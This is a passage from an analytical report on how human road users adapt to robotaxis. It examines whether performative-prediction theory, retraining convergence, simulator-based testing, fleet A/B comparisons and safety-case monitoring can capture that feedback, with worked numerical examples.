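The original theory lets people respond to a model's exact parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues repeat a remark by Izzo and colleagues that this is unlikely unless the population are mostly data scientists, and that people respond instead to a few simple features of the model's behaviour. A pedestrian can see how early a car brakes, how much room it leaves and whether it creeps forward while she crosses. A small adjustment to one threshold might alter all three of these, even though a release that changes millions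 of parameters might alter none.

Mofakhami and colleagues made the data depend on predictions, which is closer to the robotaxi case, but a pedestrian sees the car's motion, not its predictions. Outcome performativity doesn't fit either, because it assumes that only the prediction about a person affects her outcome. A pedestrian's choice today may also depend on how a robotaxi behaved around her last month, or around someone she was watching.

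The simplest fix is to redefine θ as a short list of visible traits, as the example did with a single number for caution. The convergence condition then applies to changes in those traits, if the list is complete. If people respond to something that isn't on the list, two policies with the same θ will produce different traffic. News reports are a likely example, since a widely read story about assertive robotaxis could change how people cross the street before they have encountered one. Researchers could find the relevant traits by varying them one at a time, such as by having a car brake early in some encounters and late in others while stopping at the same place. But unless they continued for months with the same people, they would learn about quick reactions but not habits.

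### Is the reaction weak enough?

Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if ε is below γ/β, and nobody has measured ε for robotaxis. Measuring it would require comparing people's habits under two automated policies. The recorded differences in following distance are small, but they come from comparing automated cars with human-driven ones.

To estimate ε, researchers would have to record which release was driving in each encounter. They would also need a record of what the car predicted the other person would do and what the car did in response, which is the equivalent of the stored predictions that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues rely on. Even then, comparing two policies gives only one slope, which is a lower limit on ε.

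Where the training data come from can weaken the feedback. One way to train a driving policy is to imitate human drivers, as Rahmani and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey of traffic simulation. The software adjusts θ until its actions are close to the ones that people took in the same situations:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ the human driver's action and π_θ(sᵢ) the action that the policy would take. Recordings from human-driven cars contain few people who are reacting to a robotaxi, so the policy has little influence on its own training data. This makes retraining more likely to settle, in the same way as Lee and Zrnic's share of outside data. It also means that the policy learns little about the bolder pedestrians it will meet.

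Farina and Perdomo's guarantee needs no limit on ε, but the random mixture it relies on would include driving policies that the company had replaced because they were less safe. People would probably also base their habits on the whole mixture, a case that the guarantee for a single learner doesn't cover.

### A loss for a system that acts

A modern driving policy is usually a neural network, so it needs Mofakhami and colleagues' version of the theory, which requires the loss to be strongly convex only in the predictions. Even that is a problem for driving. If a cyclist has stopped in the middle of the road, passing on either side may be safe, but the average of the two plans hits the cyclist. Squared error on steering angles is strongly convex, and it gives that average a low loss if half of the recorded drivers went each way. A loss that accounted for the collision would be higher for the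 average than for either pass, so it can't be convex. This version also assumes that deploying the model produces no new kinds of cases, but people might well do things in front of a robotaxi that they would never try with a human driver.

The requirement of strong convexity is therefore the least likely to hold. The network simulations showed that retraining can still work without it. A developer could get some idea of the risk by refitting a policy to the same recordings from several random starting points. If the resulting policies drove very differently, the next release would depend partly on chance.

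A more basic problem is that retraining depends on being able to score any candidate model on data that the current model produced. This is easy for a credit model, because the applicant's features and repayment are on record and the developer can compare any new prediction with them. It is harder for a driving policy because the record is incomplete. If the current policy waited at a junction and a candidate would have edged forward, the recording doesn't show whether the other driver would have braked.

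Simulators have to assume how people would respond to the candidate car. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular ones use simple rules for the surrounding traffic or replay recorded movements. In a replay, a pedestrian keeps walking along her recorded path even if the candidate car is now standing on it. The developer therefore needs a model of how people respond within an encounter, as with the planners at the start of this section. To retrain, the developer estimates people's current habits, h, from recent recordings, then looks for the θ that does best on Enc(θ, h). Any error in the model of responses within an encounter affects the next release, and so the habits that people form around it.

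Performative reinforcement learning extends the theory to systems that act. Its V(π′; π) has the right form because it measures how well a new policy π′ performs in the environment that an old policy π created. But its theorems cover only finitely many states and need the very large penalty described earlier. Researchers could also test whether a model of quick reactions stays accurate when the policy changes, by comparing its forecasts with recordings from the first weeks after a release.

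The choice of loss matters more for a car than for a forecaster. Suppose the developer in the invented example scored each encounter separately by squared prediction error, (θ − 0.10 − y)², where y is 1 if the driver pushed in and 0 if not. Retraining would give the same releases as before, but zero caution would be performatively optimal, with a performative risk of 0.07 compared with 0.199 at the stable policy. Only 5% of drivers push in when the car shows no caution, so drivers' behaviour is easy to predict, but the car would be unprepared for the ones who do. As in lending, the developer can fix this by including the harm in the loss, although the convergence theorems may then no longer apply.

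### A vocabulary or a tool?

None of the six assumptions, as originally stated, clearly holds for robotaxis. The extensions fix several of them one at a time, but no single theorem in this literature covers a neural network that takes actions, shares the road with competitors and encounters people who learn slowly from what they see.

The reason to use the theory anyway is that it separates questions that are easy to confuse. A developer who reports that the latest release needs no further changes has described a stable policy, but the example shows that a stable policy can be very bad. A trial in the first week of a release measures Enc(θ, h) with the old habits, whereas the company's customers will experience D(θ) once habits have adjusted. Engineers could have made these distinctions without the theory, but the planners with fixed models of the driver suggest that they often didn't.

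However, the theory provides a vocabulary that can't predict, until someone measures how people react to the cars, whether successive releases will settle, overshoot or grow more cautious until the cars hardly move. Sagheb and colleagues found in an experiment that people's responses change over repeated encounters, and their remedy came from control theory. At present, performative prediction is more useful to robotaxi researchers as a guide to what to measure than as a source of guarantees.

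De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that the right response to feedback is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". Because a model and its surroundings change together, the best model at one moment may not be the best at the next. They would judge a model by its effects and require only that it improve on the organisation's current practice. They write about government uses such as social services and criminal justice, but their argument suits robotaxis well. New releases, larger fleets and new competitors may keep moving the equilibrium before anyone reaches it.

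Judging releases by their effects would have helped in the invented example. When the slope is 0.6, a company that compared costs after each release could stop at a caution of 0.15, near the optimum, but it might miss the signal to stop because the cost of the next release is only 1% higher. When the slope is 1.2, the increase is much easier to notice, because moving from no caution to 0.15 doubles the cost, from 0.0275 to 0.055.

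That warning comes only after people have adapted. On the first day of the new release, 5% of drivers still push in, the share the policy was built for, and the cost is 0.005. A company that judged the release in its first weeks would see its costs fall by four-fifths and carry on. Following De Unánue and Sobrino's advice therefore requires knowing how strongly people react and how long they take, which is some of the same missing information that the theory requires.

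## What adaptation means for safety evidence

A company that wants to put automated cars on public roads has to argue that they are safe enough and support the argument with tests and driving records. Engineers call this a safety case. The evidence reflects how particular people behaved at a particular time, so if people change their habits, it may no longer describe the traffic the cars meet.

### A domain that stays the same while people change

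The operational design domain limits what a safety case has to cover. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) says the usual parameters of such a domain include road geometry, weather and time of day. A University of Michigan study by Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses a domain limited to American city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather.

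A company can check these conditions with a map, a clock and a weather forecast, but they don't cover how people behave around the car, which also affects the crash rate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that pedestrians step out late 100 times per million miles and the car fails to stop for one in 100 of them. That gives one crash per million miles. If pedestrians learn that the cars nearly always stop, and step out late twice as often, there will be two crashes per million miles, even though the roads, weather and software haven't changed. A repeat of the original track test would give the same result as before, because the car still stops for 99 out of 100 pedestrians who step out late.

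Adaptation can also make the evidence too pessimistic. If drivers learn to anticipate where a robotaxi will brake, its first-year crash record overstates the later risk.

Some ways of counting crashes would hide harm from adaptation. In its chapter on defining the product, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) excludes from performance evaluations any collision that another road user causes through misconduct and that the automated system can't prevent. This is reasonable if the misconduct has nothing to do with the system. But if drivers cut in because they have learned that the cars give way, the evaluation would leave out crashes that the driving policy helped cause.

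### Why a tiny shift can double the crash rate

The theory measures changes in behaviour with the earth mover's distance, which hardly registers a change in rare events. Suppose that one mile in a million contains a crash. We can describe each mile by the smallest gap between the car and anyone else, so that a crash is a gap of zero. Now people behave differently on one further mile in a million, and a gap of 2 metres there becomes zero. The crash rate has doubled, but the distribution has moved by only

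W₁ = 0.000001 × 2 m = 0.002 mm

By comparison, drivers in slow traffic followed Waymo cars about 1.5 metres more closely than they followed human-driven cars. If the smallest gap on almost every mile shrank by 1.5 metres but never reached zero, the distribution would move 750,000 times as far with no extra crashes.

A low sensitivity ε can therefore guarantee that retraining settles and still allow a large rise in crashes. Using W₁ to rule out even a 10% rise of this kind would require measuring W₁ to within 0.0002 mm. If the gap varies from mile to mile with a standard deviation of 1 metre, estimating just its average that precisely would take about 25 trillion miles of driving.

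A slight change in everyone's behaviour can cause as many extra crashes as a large change in a few people's. Suppose a car has one encounter per mile, the difficulty of these encounters follows a bell curve, and the car crashes when difficulty is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. It would then crash about once in a million miles. If every encounter becomes 0.15 standard deviations harder, the rate roughly doubles, to about 2.1 per million miles, because a bell curve thins out quickly at its ends.

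Researchers could detect this second kind of change with relatively little data. About 700 encounters before the change and 700 after would give them an 80% chance of detecting the shift in average difficulty at the 5% significance level. Detecting the doubling from crashes alone would take about 23 million miles before and as many after. But measuring the average would not help them detect the first kind of change, in which almost everyone behaves as before.

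### Simulated road users who react but do not learn

Because crashes are rare, developers do much of their testing in simulators. Many of these replay recorded movements or use simple rules for the surrounding traffic. In better, closed-loop simulators, the simulated road users receive new information at every step and respond to what the car does. Rahmani and colleagues count this interaction among the main things a simulator of mixed traffic must get right.

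The Michigan assessment includes a simulator of this kind. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the assessment's current two-part method.

The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, checks 14 basic skills in set situations. In one, another car cuts in front of the automated car. The other car keeps a constant speed and does not react to the automated car after beginning to move over, which makes the test easy to run on a real track. Liu and colleagues choose the cases by how hard the automated car must brake, compared with the braking of human drivers in recorded cut-ins. The cases cover a range of difficulty and are not meant to match how often each occurs on the road. A pass therefore remains useful evidence if drivers begin to make the same risky cut-ins more often. It is not evidence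 about cut-ins so close that no braking would help, because the test leaves those out.

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. The probability of a whole run is

P(run) = P(s₀) × Π P(uₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ holds the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at step k, and uₖ is what the human drivers do next. The drivers react to the automated car because its position and speed are part of sₖ. They have no memory of earlier drives, so a driver who meets the car for the thousandth time behaves as she did the first time. In the notation of the previous section, the simulator samples from Enc(θ, h) with people's habits, h, fixed.

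The simulated drivers also make mistakes, such as overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which each driver has a small chance of doing at each step. Liu and colleagues adjust the chances of various errors until the mix of crashes resembles real records. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated human crash rate is 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records from 2016 to 2021. This match is evidence about how people drove around one another in those years, but it can't show how they would drive around robotaxis after a year of sharing the road with them.

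Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It passed 6 of the 14 competency tests, often by being very cautious, and over-reacted to 81% of cut-ins. Real drivers might learn from this that they can cut in freely, but the simulated drivers can't learn this. In Part I, Liu and colleagues warn that late braking erodes other road users' confidence and may make them hesitate, but their traffic model has no term for such a change.

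The system also passed six tests in the 2025 version of the study, but not the same six. Between 2025 and 2026, it went from failing to passing the cut-in test, and from passing to failing the test for turning left across traffic. The number of cut-in cases fell from 46 to 36 and the number of left-turn cases rose from 53 to 91, so the results could have changed even if the software had not. If the choice of cases can alter which tests a system passes, a change in how people behave on the road could too.

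The crash-rate test contains a partial remedy, although Liu and colleagues do not present it as one. To save time, they make dangerous manoeuvres more likely than in real traffic. If q is the new probability of each action, they correct for this by giving every run the weight

W = Π P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

A run that depends on a manoeuvre the simulated drivers made 1,000 times more likely counts for a thousandth as much. This makes the estimated crash rate unbiased for drivers who behave according to P. If habits change from P to P′, P′ replaces P in the weight. A company could therefore recalculate the crash rate for bolder drivers from runs it already has. If dangerous cut-ins became twice as common, each run with one such cut-in would count about twice as much. The calculation can show how much bolder drivers could get before the cars became unacceptably dangerous, but it can't predict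 whether drivers will become bolder. It works only for manoeuvres the simulated drivers sometimes make.

### Two versions on the same street

A company can also test new software by installing it in part of its fleet and comparing it with the old version. Even if the company assigns the versions to cars at random, the software in one car affects the results of another, because people on the street can't tell which version a car is running. They form one set of habits from all the cars they meet, and both versions then drive among people with those habits. Statisticians call this interference.

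The invented example from the previous section shows how badly this can mislead. There, the share of drivers who push in is 0.05 plus 0.6 times the cars' average caution. Suppose a company's old version has a caution of 0.24, and refitting next produces a new version with a caution of 0.294. Once people have adapted to each mixture, the results are as follows.

| Share of fleet on the new version | Drivers who push in | Cost of old version | Cost of new version |
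|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.4% | 0.0223 | – |
| 10% | 19.7% | 0.0230 | 0.0197 |
| 50% | 21.0% | 0.0259 | 0.0213 |
| 90% | 22.3% | 0.0292 | 0.0232 |
| 100% | 22.6% | – | 0.0237 |

The new version has the lower cost in every comparison, and its lead grows as the release proceeds. Yet the company's cost rises from 0.0223 to 0.0237. The new version makes drivers bolder, which raises the cost of both versions, so comparing them doesn't reveal the increase. The comparison does correctly measure how well each version copes with people's current behavior. It is also a good way to find a software fault before every car has it.

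### Different cities, different periods

To measure habits, the company has to give different groups of people different versions, most obviously by city. It could install the new version in some cities, keep the old one in others, and compare how much behaviour changes in each. If the share of pedestrians who step out rises by 6 percentage points in the cities with the new version and 3 points in those with the old, the estimated effect of the new version is 3 points.

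This assumes that behaviour would have changed equally in all the cities under the same version. That may be wrong if the cars arrived in some cities a year earlier, because people there have less left to learn. A wet winter, a police campaign or a competitor's arrival could also affect one city and not another. Residents travel between cities, and news of a crash in one reaches the others.

The sample is also small, because each city counts as one unit however many encounters the cars record there. With four cities, two on each version, there are only six ways to assign the versions, so even the most extreme difference, in either direction, would arise by chance one time in three. With ten cities, five on each version, there are 252 ways, and the probability falls to 0.8%. Waymo served the public in ten American cities in early 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, so a ten-city experiment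 would have needed all of them.

The operator could also use a hold-out set, a group that it shields from the model's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* discusses these sets mainly for medicine, where withholding a useful prediction raises ethical concerns. For robotaxis, the hold-out could be a district with no service. There the operator could observe how road users' behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the robotaxis, though residents would still meet the cars elsewhere.

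The company could instead alternate the versions in one city. This removes the differences between places, but each period must be long enough for habits to change. Suppose people move a fifth of the remaining way towards their eventual habits each month. If the company switches versions monthly, the difference in habits measured at the end of each period is only about 11% of what it would be if each version were used permanently. Switching yearly raises this to 87%, but a single pair of periods then takes two years and can't separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed in that time.

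### A guarantee for cautious expansion

*Performative Risk Control*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), offers a way to relax a safety setting gradually while people react to it. The setting is a single threshold, λ, and higher values are more cautious. A lender, for example, might approve applicants automatically only if their predicted risk is below 1 − λ, and send the rest to a human reviewer. The operator chooses a limit, α, for the performative risk and starts at a threshold where the loss is zero. In each round it collects new cases under the current threshold, λₜ₋₁, and moves to the lowest λ for which

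loss of λ on current cases + sampling margin + τ(λₜ₋₁ − λ) ≤ α

The last term allows for people's reaction to the new threshold, and it grows with the size of the change. Suppose the limit is 10%, the current threshold is 0.8, the sampling margin is 1% and τ is 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.7, with a loss of 4% on current cases, is allowed because the total is 4% + 1% + 4% = 9%. Lowering it to 0.65, with a loss of 5%, is not allowed because the total is 5% + 1% + 6% = 12%.

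Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the operator chooses, every threshold deployed keeps the performative risk at or below α. The final threshold also brings that risk within a chosen distance of α, which prevents the method from settling on a needlessly cautious threshold. They simulated the method on credit records, where applicants could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 to gain approval. With 2,000 cases per round, the method kept the performative risk under a limit of 0.3.

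The guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the sensitivity, here the most that the distribution of losses can move per unit of change in the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that an operator estimate this from knowledge of the problem. A robotaxi company has no such estimate, and its fleet would have trouble with the other assumptions too:

- **More caution must never increase the loss on a given case.** A car that brakes earlier or harder may avoid a pedestrian and cause the driver behind to hit it.
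- **Some setting must have no loss at all.** For a fleet that means parking the cars, and parked cars collect no data on encounters. Human safety drivers are the nearest equivalent to the lender's reviewers, but they reduce the risk without removing it.
- **The operator must be able to score a new threshold on current cases.** For driving, recordings alone don't allow this, as the previous section explained.
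- **Each round needs independent cases from people who have finished reacting.** Robotaxis meet many of the same people every day, and habits may take months to settle.

The number of miles needed is another obstacle. Suppose the limit is one crash per million miles, and the company accepts a total failure chance of 10% across at most 100 rounds. To get a sampling margin of half the limit, the company would need about 43 million miles in each round, nearly as many as all the Waymo miles in the IIHS crash study.

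The method is more realistic for common events. If the company limited hard braking to 1% of encounters, it would need about 17,000 encounters per round to get a sampling margin of a quarter of that limit. The guarantee would then cover hard braking but not crashes, even if the fleet met the other assumptions. Taking small steps and leaving room for a reaction is still sensible without a guarantee.

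### Sorting systems by strength and impact

A company that can't measure people's reaction well may still need to decide how worried to be about it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* proposes a matrix for this, with performative strength (how much deployment changes the data) on one axis and performative impact (how serious the consequences of that change are) on the other. Each can be low, medium or high.

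Impact here means only the harm or benefit that comes from the feedback. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but its performative impact is negligible because it doesn't change the storm. Likewise, a robotaxi's impact is high if changes in people's behaviour around the cars could cause deaths, not just because a car can kill someone.

The paper recommends ordinary monitoring for systems with low strength and low or medium impact. It treats automatic retraining as safe for systems with low impact and medium or high strength. It places all high-impact systems, whatever their strength, in a third zone, where people should oversee any redesign and avoid automatic retraining.

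None of the nine examples is a vehicle, and the paper acknowledges that placing a system in the matrix is subjective. The rare-event calculation suggests putting robotaxis in the high-impact row even if their strength turns out to be low. That placement is clear without measuring ε, but it implies only that somebody should watch closely. The matrix does not specify what to measure or how large a change should stop a release.

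### What monitoring would have to record

Existing frameworks already call for companies to keep checking a system after its release. The New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), developed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), includes in-service monitoring and reporting. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that this monitoring covers the whole life of a system, including software updates. The paper also notes that changes in how people interact with the vehicles may create situations nobody knew about when the system was approved.

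But the early warning it calls for is a sign that the system is responding differently from what testers expected. If twice as many pedestrians step out and the car stops correctly for nearly all of them, it is responding as they expected. American crash reports can also miss such a change in pedestrian behaviour, as noted earlier. UL 4600, a standard for assessing the safety case of an automated product, has a wider scope, but Liu and colleagues criticise it and several international standards for concentrating on the vehicle and neglecting its interaction with surrounding traffic.

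*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* comes closer to what adaptation requires. It calls for monitoring in the field how the real environment differs from the modelled one, and allows the operator to switch the system off temporarily on certain stretches of road. To apply this to road users, a company would have to write its assumptions about them into the safety case. In the example at the start of this section, the assumption would be that pedestrians step out late no more than 100 times per million miles.

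The company could check that assumption far sooner than the crash rate. Late step-outs are 100 times as common as crashes in the example, so detecting a 50% rise would take about 780,000 miles before the change and the same number after it, instead of 78 million each. The company would have to count step-outs separately for each district and software version, because a rise in one place might not show in the total. It would also have to keep checking that the car fails to stop for only one late step-out in 100. If pedestrians began to step out later as well as more often, that failure rate would rise too, and the count of step-outs would understate the danger.
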